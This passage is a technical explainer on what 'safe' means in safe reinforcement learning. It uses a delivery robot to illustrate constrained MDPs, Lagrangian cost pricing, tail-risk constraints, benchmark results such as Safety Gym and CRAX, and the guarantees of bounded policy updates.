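# What "safe" means in safe reinforcement learning, and what it leaves out

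## What is reinforcement learning, and what have researchers meant by calling it safe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Nobody shows the agent the correct action. Each time it acts, its surroundings (the environment) change and it receives a reward, and over many repetitions it shifts towards the actions that led to higher totals. Safe reinforcement learning is research that adds some guarantee to this process. Researchers disagree, often without saying so, about what the guarantee should cover.

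### The basic concepts

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. At each time step it observes a *state*, a description of its situation that might include its position, battery charge, the parcels on board and the people nearby. It then chooses an *action*, such as rolling forward, turning, waiting or handing over a parcel. The environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, since a person in a doorway may step out or stay put. The robot receives a *reward* of 1 whenever the building's computer logs a parcel as delivered, and 0 at every other step. It also receives a *cost* of 1 whenever it collides with a person, and 0 otherwise. The designers set a limit of 0.1 expected collisions per shift, or one collision in ten shifts on average. The robot has a stop button. There are vases in the corridors, and neither the reward nor the cost depends on what happens to them.

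The usual mathematical model of such a setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Learning is a search for a good policy, and the usual measure of "good" is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

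R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗ rₜ

With γ = 0.99, a parcel logged ten steps from now adds about 0.90 to the return, and one logged a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over the possible outcomes of following π. The robot's collision limit applies to an undiscounted sum over one shift.

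Adding up rewards over time lets an agent accept a loss now for a gain later. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a drone that provides network coverage. It gets the most immediate reward by hovering over a dense cluster of users, but its battery is low, and it may lose power and fail the mission if it stays. Flying to the charger lowers the next few rewards but raises the return.

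To make such trades, the agent needs to forecast what a situation is worth. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy, and the action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a there first. The agent has to estimate these values, often by using one estimate to correct another. Suppose the robot's *value estimate* for one stretch of corridor is 0.5. It rolls forward, receives no reward, and arrives at a spot with an estimate of 0.8. The first stretch now appears to be worth 0 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, so the learning algorithm moves its estimate part of the way from 0.5 towards 0.792. Researchers call this bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn before the shift ends, but an error in one estimate can spread to the estimates for neighbouring states.

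The agent must also try actions whose value it does not yet know, which is called *exploration*. A common method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. With ε = 0.05, the robot would act randomly about once every twenty steps. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a crowded corridor the robot may lurch towards somebody's legs.

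### A definition with two and/ors

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) gave a definition that later surveys still build on. It defines safe reinforcement learning as the process of learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it matters to achieve "reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during "learning and/or deployment". Each "and/or" allows three readings, so the definition covers nine kinds of guarantee. It includes a robot that reliably delivers fifty parcels a shift with no guarantee about collisions, and a robot that keeps to its collision limit after training, even if it hit many people during training.

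The breadth reflects the surveyed literature, in which risk took many forms and did not always mean physical harm. In many papers, it meant that a policy with the best average performance might still do badly in some runs because the environment is random.

García and Fernández sorted the methods into two branches. One changes what the agent optimises, most simply by judging each policy by its worst case. They reproduce an example from Matthias Heger's 1994 work in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a second has 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximises expected return picks the first. But the first policy can return as little as 44 + 2γ, while the second never returns less than 310 + 2γ, so an agent using the worst-case criterion picks the second. A related version takes the minimum over a set of possible transition functions, for designers who do not know the true one. Worst-case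 criteria make agents pessimistic. When Chris Gaskett tested a worst-case learning rule in a simulated world with a cliff, the agent became so cautious that the rule could do more harm than good.

Risk-sensitive criteria subtract a penalty for risk from the expected return. They maximise E[R] − βω, where E[R] is the expected return, ω measures risk and β sets how much the risk counts. Some researchers use the variance of the return for ω, and others use the probability of ending in an error state. Constrained criteria maximise the expected return itself, but only over policies that satisfy stated limits. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for example, the limits apply to expected costs. The few other criteria in the survey use measures from finance, such as value-at-risk.

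These criteria can identify different policies as dangerous. García and Fernández examined a grid world, first described by Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki, in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and entering an error state ends the episode. Each move has a 0.21 probability of taking the agent in an unintended direction. A policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goals, and every policy had the same worst outcome. The probability of reaching an error state therefore identifies the dangerous policy, while variance and the worst case do not.

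The other branch keeps the expected return as the objective and changes how the agent explores. The designer may supply outside knowledge, through initial knowledge of the task, a policy derived from demonstrations, or a teacher's advice during learning, or may use a measure of risk to guide which actions the agent tries. A technician might drive the robot's first hundred routes by hand and take over whenever it enters an unfamiliar corridor. García and Fernández argue that agents in high-risk settings need some outside knowledge, because an agent that explores at random has to visit a bad state before it can identify that state as bad.

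The two branches also tend to address safety at different stages. Most of the worst-case and risk-sensitive methods are designed to produce a policy that is safe at the end of training, but do little to make training itself safe. Geibel and Wysotzki's method, which penalises the probability of an error state, has to visit error states repeatedly to estimate that probability. For the delivery robot, those visits would be collisions with people. Constrained methods are a partial exception, because they confine exploration to policies that meet the limits.

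### Two later lists

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out five definitions of safety. Two are general: protection from danger, risk or injury, which they take from the Oxford dictionary, and the control of recognised dangers down to an acceptable level of risk, from Wikipedia. The remaining three come from research on learning agents:

- People label states as safe or unsafe, and an agent is safe if it never reaches an unsafe one.
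- An agent is safe if it acts, reasons and generalises in obedience to human desires.
- An agent is safe if it can get back to each state it visits from any other state it visits, so that its errors are reversible. This property is *ergodicity*.

The delivery robot can be safe under one of these definitions and unsafe under another. If its designers label every collision as an unsafe state, one collision in a year makes it unsafe, but a limit of 0.1 collisions per shift allows an expected 25 collisions in 250 shifts. A robot that rolls down an empty stairwell has no collisions, but it fails the test of reversibility because it cannot climb back up.

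Gu and colleagues list five aims for safe reinforcement learning without choosing among them: optimising cost objectives, avoiding adversarial attacks, improving undesirable situations, reducing risk and "controlling agents to be safe". The last of these is circular. Their formal problem statement is much narrower: a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximises expected return while keeping each expected cost within its bound.

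Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call the term "heavily overloaded" and find four aspects of safety in the literature. *Consistent performance* means that the agent does well under varied conditions, so the robot should still deliver when the building is crowded or its wheels are worn. *Maintaining safety constraints* means staying within limits such as the robot's collision limit. *Alignment with the true objective* means that the reward matches what people want from the task. The robot's reward falls short here because it counts parcels logged as delivered and leaves out the vases. *Accepting human intervention* includes letting people use the stop button.

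Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez then tag earlier definitions by aspect. They tag García and Fernández's definition with consistent performance and constraints. They tag the working description in Gu and colleagues with constraints only, even though the list before it included obedience to human desires, and they do the same for definitions based on keeping costs under a limit. For human intervention, they cite Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They also quote an early warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that if we cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really want. They see two lines of work in this remark, one on mechanisms for intervention and one on getting the reward right.

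Their own definition repeats García and Fernández's and adds that the system must have the right objectives and a mechanism for people to intervene. They hold that an agent with the wrong objective cannot be safe, however good its algorithm. They consider a stop button mandatory for every real-world application, although it does not make an agent safe by itself.

Few others have widened the term in this way. Wachi, Shen and Sui's 2024 review describes the constrained criterion as a common approach and says the field as a whole is hard to understand because constraints are formulated in various ways. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines safe reinforcement learning as the subfield that deals explicitly with safety constraints during learning and deployment, which drops the "reasonable performance" half of the 2015 definition.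 Bista's textbook lists seven notions of safety, all of which depend on someone having already written down the right constraints. They include limiting expected cost, keeping the probability of a violation small, and never leaving a safe set of states.

### What the formal guarantees bound

Several of the best-known guarantees concern harm, or at least events that a designer has marked as harmful. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) limits both the expected cost and how far each update may move the policy, so that the cost limit nearly holds throughout training. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) requires that the agent be able to return to its starting state with a chosen probability whenever its operators recall it.

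Other methods check individual actions. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes a safety layer that replaces a potentially unsafe action with the closest safe one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the term "provably safe" only for methods with hard guarantees, and notes that most safe reinforcement learning offers none. When the agent must learn the dynamics from noisy data, the guarantee holds only with high probability, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026).

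In other papers, "safe" has little to do with harm. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues, 2013) uses it for updates that maximise a lower bound on the improvement over the current policy, because approximation errors can otherwise make performance oscillate. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) calls a new policy safe if it performs at least as well as the one that collected the data. *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning* (Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2016) calls an algorithm safe if its value estimates converge whatever policy gathered the data. An algorithm used on the delivery robot could meet any of these three standards without ever receiving the collision signal.

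None of these guarantees requires a correct objective or a working stop button. They bound the following quantities:

| Sense of "safe" | Quantity bounded | When | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | Expected total of each cost, such as 0.1 collisions per shift | In use; approximately at each training update in the method of Achiam and colleagues | The cost function marks the right events; the agent can estimate expected cost accurately |
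| Bounded update | Average distance between the old policy's action probabilities and the new one's | At each training update | The data reflect the states that the current policy visits |
| Monotonic improvement | Any fall in expected return from one policy to the next | At each training update | The calculated lower bound on improvement holds; the starting policy is acceptable |
| Improvement on a baseline | Any shortfall in expected return against the policy that collected the data | In use, after training on a fixed dataset | The data come from the environment where the policy will run; the algorithm recognises where they are too thin |
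| Non-divergence | Error in the value estimates | In training | In the basic proof: finitely many states, bounded rewards and γ below 1 |
| Reversible exploration | Probability of failing to get back to the starting state | In training, whenever operators recall the agent | The agent's beliefs about the dynamics are sound; the starting state is itself safe |
| Action filter (shield) | Entry into forbidden states, either ruled out or improbable | At each action, in training, in use or both | The model of the dynamics is adequate; the list of forbidden states is right; a safe action exists |

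## What does a limit on expected cost guarantee?

The most common guarantee in safe reinforcement learning is a limit on expected cost, which bounds only the average. The delivery robot can meet its limit of 0.1 expected collisions per shift whether its collisions come one at a time or ten at a time.

### The constrained problem

The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds to an ordinary Markov decision process one or more cost functions c₁, …, cₘ, each with a limit d₁, …, dₘ. Every policy π then has an expected return and an expected total for each cost:

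J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

Jᵢ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]

The task is to maximise J(π) over the feasible set, which is the set of policies for which Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i. The theory assumes that this set contains at least one policy, but it may be empty. For example, if people walked into a parked robot more often than once in ten shifts, no policy would meet the robot's limit.

Theoretical work usually discounts costs in the same way as rewards, while most experiments use the plain sum over an episode, as the robot's limit does. This matters for safety because discounting makes a late collision count for less than an early one, even though it hurts the person just as much.

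When there are few states and actions and the transition probabilities are known, a computer can solve a CMDP exactly. The standard method, described by Kushwaha and colleagues, replaces the policy with variables x(s, a), the discounted share of time the agent spends taking action a in state s. The expected return and every expected cost are weighted sums of these variables, so the problem becomes a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem with efficient solvers. A robot in a real building has too many states for this method, and nobody can write down its transition probabilities, so it has to learn a policy instead.

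### How a Lagrangian method sets the price of cost

The usual learning approach turns the limit into a price. Take a single cost with limit d, and let λ ≥ 0 be the price of one unit of it. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for all policies. Maximising L is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc in place of r. The method alternates between improving the policy at the current price and correcting the price:

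1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its expected cost J_c.
2. Update the policy to earn more of the penalised reward r − λc.
3. Update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + β(J_c − d)), where β is a step size.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with λ = 0 and β = 10. Collisions carry no penalty, so it drives fast and averages 0.4 per shift. λ rises by 10 × (0.4 − 0.1) to 3, which makes one collision as bad as losing three parcels. The robot slows down near people and averages 0.25 collisions, so λ rises again, to 4.5. The robot then becomes very cautious and averages 0.06. This is below the limit, so λ falls to 4.1 and the robot speeds up a little. If all goes well, λ settles at a value where the robot averages 0.1 collisions.

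A theorem by Altman supports the procedure. As Kushwaha and colleagues state it, under mild conditions, such as finitely many states and actions, the best achievable L, minimized over λ, equals the best return in the constrained problem. Solving for λ therefore also solves the original problem. A neural network that learns from noisy estimates of its cost generally does not meet those conditions, so for such agents the method is a well-motivated heuristic.

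Even where the theorem applies, it describes only the end of learning. The Lagrange multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so violations during training are part of how the method works. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against confusing a Lagrangian method with a hard safety filter, since the policy may break the constraint while the multiplier is still adapting. Violations can continue for most of training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measured them on CarButton, a task in which a simulated car presses buttons among obstacles. With the plain multiplier update, the violation rate over training was about 90%. A PID controller, which also accounts for the size of past violations and how fast the cost is changing, reduced it only to 85%. The paper's own update rule, which uses a more elaborate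 technique from control engineering, reduced it to 50%. On a second task, CarCircle, the rates were 47% with the plain update, 53% with the PID controller and 21% with the paper's rule.

### Why the best policy spends its allowance

Under a limit of "at most 0.1 collisions per shift", an optimal policy usually averages exactly 0.1, though a designer might expect a good robot to stay well below that.

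Suppose the robot can drive carefully, delivering 40 parcels per shift with 0.02 expected collisions, or hurriedly, delivering 60 with 0.5. Careful driving leaves most of the allowance unused, so the robot can do better by driving hurriedly in one shift out of six, chosen at random. Its expected collisions are (5/6) × 0.02 + (1/6) × 0.5 = 0.1, which still meets the limit, and its expected deliveries rise to about 43. In general, if a policy leaves some of its allowance unused and a riskier policy has a higher return, mixing in a little of the riskier one raises the return without breaking the limit, so the first policy was not optimal. The exception is when the policy with the highest return of all already meets the limit, so the limit does not bind.

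The multiplier λ gives the same information. If λ is above zero at the optimum, the policy's expected cost equals the limit, and if λ is zero, the limit does not reduce the best achievable return. Altman also showed that a finite CMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, though it may have to randomise between actions to meet the limit exactly.

This randomising draws a well-known complaint. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) point out in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that an optimal solution to a CMDP can mix rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent, overly conservative behaviour. The robot that hurries every sixth shift is a mild case. Its average stays within the limit, but people who meet it on a hurried shift face 25 times the collision rate of a careful shift.

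### Averages, tails and single steps

Two further policies for the robot show the gap. Policy A leads to 10 collisions in 1% of shifts, policy B leads to 1 collision in 10% of shifts, and neither leads to any in the remaining shifts. Both average 0.1 collisions per shift, so a limit on expected cost allows both or neither. Other kinds of limit can allow one and rule out the other, but which one they favour depends on the limit. In the table, C is the number of collisions in a shift.

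| What the designer limits | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, E[C] | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of any collision, P(C > 0) | 1% | 10% |
| Probability of more than five collisions, P(C > 5) | 1% | 0% |
| Average of the worst 1% of shifts | 10 | 1 |
| Cost at every single step (no collision ever) | Fails in 1% of shifts | Fails in 10% of shifts |

The limit on expected cost does constrain the risk in individual shifts. Because costs are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of k or more collisions is at most 0.1/k. The robot therefore has at most a 10% chance of any collision in a shift and at most a 1% chance of ten or more. Policy B reaches the first of these bounds and policy A reaches the second.

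A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold ℓ, written P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε. Researchers also call it a value-at-risk constraint, after the equivalent measure in finance. It doesn't limit how far the total cost can exceed ℓ. With ℓ = 0 and ε = 1%, policy A passes and policy B fails, even though A's bad shifts are ten times worse.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) fixes this by averaging the cost over the worst ε share of outcomes. For the worst 1% of shifts, CVaR is 10 under policy A and 1 under policy B. But whether CVaR distinguishes the policies depends on ε. Over the worst 10% of shifts, policy A averages 1 collision, since nine-tenths of those shifts have none, and policy B also averages 1, so CVaR is the same for both.

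A CVaR limit is stricter than a chance constraint with the same ε and ℓ. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use this fact: if the worst 1% of shifts average no more than ℓ collisions, then at most 1% of shifts can have more than ℓ. The difficulty is in the estimation. In a batch of 100 shifts, the worst 1% is a single shift, so the estimate jumps about from batch to batch, and it gets worse as ε shrinks. Their method replaces the tail estimate with a bound that needs only the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost, which every shift in the batch helps to estimate:

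P(C − μ ≥ k) ≤ σ² / (σ² + k²), for any k > 0

For policy A, the mean is 0.1 and the variance 0.99, so the bound limits the chance of five or more collisions to about 4%, while the true chance is 1%. Because the bound is conservative, the agent must reject some acceptable policies. In tests on three simulated environments, this was the only method that reliably kept to the chance constraint in all three during training.

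The strictest option is a limit that applies at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque limit. Exceeding it once can ruin the motor, even if the average torque stays within the limit. They also list the dose a patient receives and the pressure in a chemical plant.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven formulations of such limits in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and work out how they relate. Four bound an expectation or a probability, and three must hold with probability one. A limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states is a limit on expected cost in which each visit costs 1. It also caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. But a limit on that probability does not put the same limit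 on the expected number of visits. For example, a robot with a 10% chance of a bad shift could have ten collisions in each bad shift, which makes the expected number of collisions 1 per shift.

If the episode ends at the first unsafe event, the cost can never exceed 1, and its expected value equals the probability of the event (apart from discounting). For example, if the robot ended its shift and returned to its dock after any collision, the limit of 0.1 would cap the chance of a collision in a shift at 10%.

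Wachi and colleagues also show that a limit on a total can become a limit on each step. The agent keeps track of its remaining allowance, η. It starts at the limit ξ and changes after each step by

ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − cₜ) / γ_c

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. The total stays within ξ exactly when no step costs more than the allowance left at that point. Suppose the robot may have at most two collisions in any shift, with no discounting. After the first collision, it has one left, and after the second, it must not collide again. The agent needs to observe η for this to work, so that it can drive more carefully when little is left. A hard limit of 0.1 collisions in every shift would be a ban, since collisions come in whole numbers.

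Reviewers disagree on whether per-step or cumulative constraints are easier to work with. Wachi and colleagues call per-step constraints easier, in theory and in practice, while Kushwaha and colleagues call them significantly harder. They probably have different difficulties in mind. Checking one step against one number is simpler than forecasting a total, but a policy that never exceeds the limit under any random outcome is harder to find and sometimes does not exist. Wachi and colleagues add that requiring limits to hold with probability one usually reduces the agent's reward. In their overview of algorithms, methods for cumulative limits mostly guarantee safety only after learning has converged, if at all, while methods for per-step limits typically guarantee it during training as well.

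### Worst cases and variance

Worst-case and variance criteria need no cost function because they apply to the return itself. In Matthias Heger's example from the previous section, choosing by the worst-case criterion gives up one unit of expected return to raise the worst outcome by 266, a trade that seems excellent with these numbers. The criterion would select the same policy if the rejected one had an expected return of 1,000, or if its bad outcome occurred only once in a billion runs, because it compares only the worst outcomes, regardless of their probability or the expected return given up.

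Heger's learning rule makes this worse. García and Fernández give it as

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) )

The estimate for an action can go down but never up. If the agent slips off a cliff once in a thousand passes along the edge, its estimate for walking there drops to the value of falling, and later safe passes don't raise it. This helps explain Chris Gaskett's finding of "extreme pessimism" in his simulated cliff world. Gaskett tried a compromise that blends the best and worst next actions, with a weight β on the worst. At β = 0.5, the agent was as pessimistic as under Heger's rule, though it sometimes reached the goal. Heger's own remedy was to ignore outcomes with probability below a chosen level α, which brings the criterion close to a chance constraint.

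Variance is a weaker proxy for danger. The variance in collisions does differ between the two robot policies, at 0.99 for A and 0.09 for B, but a robot that had exactly ten collisions in every shift would have a variance of zero. García and Fernández add that variance penalises unusually good outcomes as much as bad ones, that it can understate rare but severe events, and that finding the policy with the best mix of mean and variance is computationally intractable in general.

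### The case for a separate cost function

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argue against the simpler approach of subtracting a fixed penalty for each collision from the reward. They propose that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its main formalism for safe exploration, with one signal for the task and others for safety.

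Their main argument is that no formula turns a safety requirement, such as "no more than one collision in ten shifts", into a penalty that the designer can check before training. The agent learns to be unsafe if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large. A fixed penalty also doesn't address safety during training, even if the final policy turns out well.

The duality theorem limits how much this argument can prove. With the right penalty λ per collision, measured in parcels, the penalised reward and the constrained problem have the same best value, so a fixed penalty could in principle work as well as the constraint. The constraint's advantage is practical, because the designer only has to state a limit on collisions and the algorithm searches for λ. The right λ also depends on the building, the traffic and the robot's skill, so a penalty tuned for one building would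 be wrong for the next, while the limit could stay the same.

Ray and colleagues conjecture that separate reward and cost signals may transfer better between tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another. They also hold that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that a threshold captures this. That is plausible for some costs, such as wear on a motor. It is much less plausible for collisions with people, where 0.02 per shift is clearly better than 0.1 but the constrained objective does not reward the improvement.

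They reject several other definitions of safety on the same grounds. Steady improvement in return, low variance of return and a guaranteed minimum return all measure task performance and safety with a single number. They consider reversibility a useful rule of thumb in some robotics problems, but requiring it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. They also answer the objection that a cost function can be as wrong as a reward function, which a later section discusses.

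### Safety Gym

To measure progress, Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments. Its three robots are Point, which turns and moves on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has three tasks, which are reaching a series of goals, pressing the right buttons, and pushing a box to a target. The dangers include marked areas on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Every combination of robot and task comes at three levels: level 0 has no dangers, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. This gives 18 environments with constraints and 9 without. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe route.

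By default, each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the experiments limit the expected total cost to 25, so an agent can spend 2.5% of its time in contact with dangers and still meet the limit. The designers also choose what counts as a danger. In the level 1 goal tasks, the scene includes a vase, but hitting it adds no cost.

Ray and colleagues recommend three measures: the final policy's return, its expected cost, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. The cost rate includes harm done during training, which a test of the final policy would miss. They rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that keeps it.

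They compared two standard algorithms that ignore cost, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). CPO recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update and has a bound, explained in the next section, on how far the cost can exceed the limit. The table gives averages over all 18 constrained environments as fractions of PPO's result. "Violation" is the amount by which the final policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, so 0 means the policy complies.

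| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of the Lagrangian methods, but its excess over the cost limit was more than half that of an algorithm that ignored cost. Ray and colleagues attribute this excess to approximation errors and note that the result contradicts the 2017 paper, led by Achiam, that introduced CPO. The comparison with that paper is inexact. They left out a learned failure predictor that the original experiments had used, tuned the settings by hand and ran each algorithm with only three random seeds. Still, the gap is wide, and it shows that a theoretical bound may not hold when costs are estimated.

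The Lagrangian methods sometimes complied by achieving nothing. On the six Doggo environments, PPO-Lagrangian had almost no violation and a normalised return of 0.0, although the same robot learned to run and reach goals when trained without constraints. The constrained objective permits this whenever the agent fails to find anything better.

### What the newer benchmarks show

Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium (2023), kept the limit of 25. Later suites moved into new settings. HASARD (2025) uses a first-person shooter engine, and SafeOR-Gym (2025) covers operations research problems. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) present the largest recent comparison in *CRAX*. Their simulator runs on graphics processors, which let them train seven safe methods and plain PPO on eight tasks at three levels, with ten seeds each and 500 million steps per run. They call a policy safe if its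 average cost per episode is below 25. A method wins one of the 24 task levels if it earns the highest reward among those whose policies are safe.

| Method | How it treats cost | Task levels where safe | Wins out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts a fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a price | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts a price with a PID controller | 79% | 1 |
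| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining allowance | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty when the agent breaks the limit | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Bounds each update and its expected cost | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |

No method is best overall. PPO-Lagrangian is again the safest and again earns little reward. The fixed penalty performs much as Ray and colleagues predicted. It is safe on 88% of tasks at the easiest level, 38% at the next and 25% at the hardest.

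The rankings are fragile, however. On Point Push, changing one general PPO setting, but not how the methods handled cost, raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. Tomilin and colleagues also found that with three seeds, the usual number in older work, the 95% confidence interval on a score was about ±40% of the mean. Agents that had to learn from camera images did worse on both reward and cost. On five of the eight tasks, even unconstrained PPO learned nothing useful from images. On the other three, the safe methods gave up reward without reliably meeting the limit.

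Lagrangian methods did worse in other tests. In *SteinGate* (2026), Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO ran above the cost limit for long stretches, and CPO ran close to it or over it. The paper proposes a competing method, so there was less reason to tune the older ones well. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports results for FOCOPS, P3O and a third method, CUP, on a driving task called FormulaOne with the same limit of 25. All three met the limit at the easiest level, but at the next level every run exceeded it, with mean costs from 45 for FOCOPS to 133 for P3O. Each run had only a million training steps, and no agent completed even one stage of the route.

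All of these results judge safety by the average, so an agent that resembles policy A scores the same as one that resembles policy B. Moghimi and Ávila Pires looked at individual episodes. They trained a standard Lagrangian agent with a cost limit of 25 on CarGoal, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a car drives to goals past hazards. Its mean cost was 19.2, so it was safe by the usual test. But it went over 25 in 29% of episodes, and its cost in those episodes averaged 48.

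Their alternative limits the expected excess, E[max(C − b, 0)], where b is the budget. Episodes that stay under the budget contribute zero, so they cannot offset episodes that exceed it. The agent also observes how much of its budget it has used. It exceeded the budget in 9% of episodes, with an average cost of 31 in those episodes, and its return fell from 36.7 to 33.3. A version trained only for that budget exceeded it in 0.7% of episodes and had a return of 30.1. In this task, the agent could avoid most of the episodes that exceeded the budget by giving up about 9% to 18% of its return.

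They also tested a separate limit for each kind of danger. Most benchmarks add all costs together, so an agent can drive through a hazard and still meet the limit by avoiding vases. On a harder version of CarGoal, an agent with one limit for each of three kinds of cost earned a return of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5, while an agent with a single combined limit earned 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2.

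How often an agent exceeds its limit is separate from how much it exceeds it by. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two agents that adapt to a new task without retraining, on a task with a simulated four-legged robot. One exceeded its limit in 18% of episodes, by about 12 each time, and the other in 36%, by about 6. The average excess over all episodes was about 2.2 for both.

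## What do bounded updates and monotonic improvement guarantee?

During training, an agent runs hundreds or thousands of policies. Two further guarantees concern the step from one policy to the next. A *bounded update* keeps the new policy close to the old one. *Monotonic improvement* means that no update lowers the expected return. Researchers usually pursue them together, because an agent has to predict how well a new policy will do from data the old policy gathered.

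### Why learning can make a policy worse

Policy iteration alternates between computing the value of every action under the current policy and switching to a "greedy" policy that takes the highest-valued action in each state. If the values are exact, the new policy is never worse than the old one. But a neural network only estimates these values, and *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) describes how the greedy step tends to pick actions whose values the network has overestimated.

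Pirotta and colleagues report that the return usually climbs quickly over the first few iterations, then gets stuck or oscillates. If it oscillates, a delivery robot that learns on the job could deliver fewer parcels one week than the week before, for no apparent reason.

### The performance-difference identity

The remedy starts from an exact formula for the difference between two policies. Define the *advantage* of an action as

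A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

This is the gain from taking action a once in state s and then following π, compared with following π throughout. Let d_π be the distribution of states that the agent visits under π, with later visits discounted. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on the identity

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_π(s, a)], where s follows d_π′ and a follows π′

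The proof adds up the discounted advantages along a trajectory of the new policy π′. On average, the advantage at step t equals rₜ + γV_π(sₜ₊₁) − V_π(sₜ). In the discounted sum, the value of each state after s₀ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. This leaves the discounted rewards, whose expected sum is J(π′), and −V_π(s₀), whose expectation is −J(π).

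The difficulty is that the states in this formula come from the new policy, which the agent has not yet run. Its data come from the old one. The usual substitute therefore averages over the old policy's states:

L_π(π′) = J(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_π(s, a)], where s follows d_π and a follows π′

This predicted return can be badly wrong. Suppose the delivery robot passes one fork per shift. The old policy takes the side corridor 1% of the time and drives slowly there, which gains one parcel compared with the main corridor. The new policy always takes the side corridor, which would gain 0.99 parcels per shift on average if it also drove slowly. But its network has learned to drive fast elsewhere, so it drives fast there too, gets stuck on the uneven floor and delivers five fewer parcels than it would by driving slowly. Leaving out discounting, the predicted change weights this loss by the old policy's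 visits and comes to 0.99 − 0.01 × 5 = +0.94 parcels. The true change is 0.99 − 5 = −4.01. Even an exact estimate of the loss from fast driving wouldn't fix the prediction, because the loss would still have a weight of only 1%.

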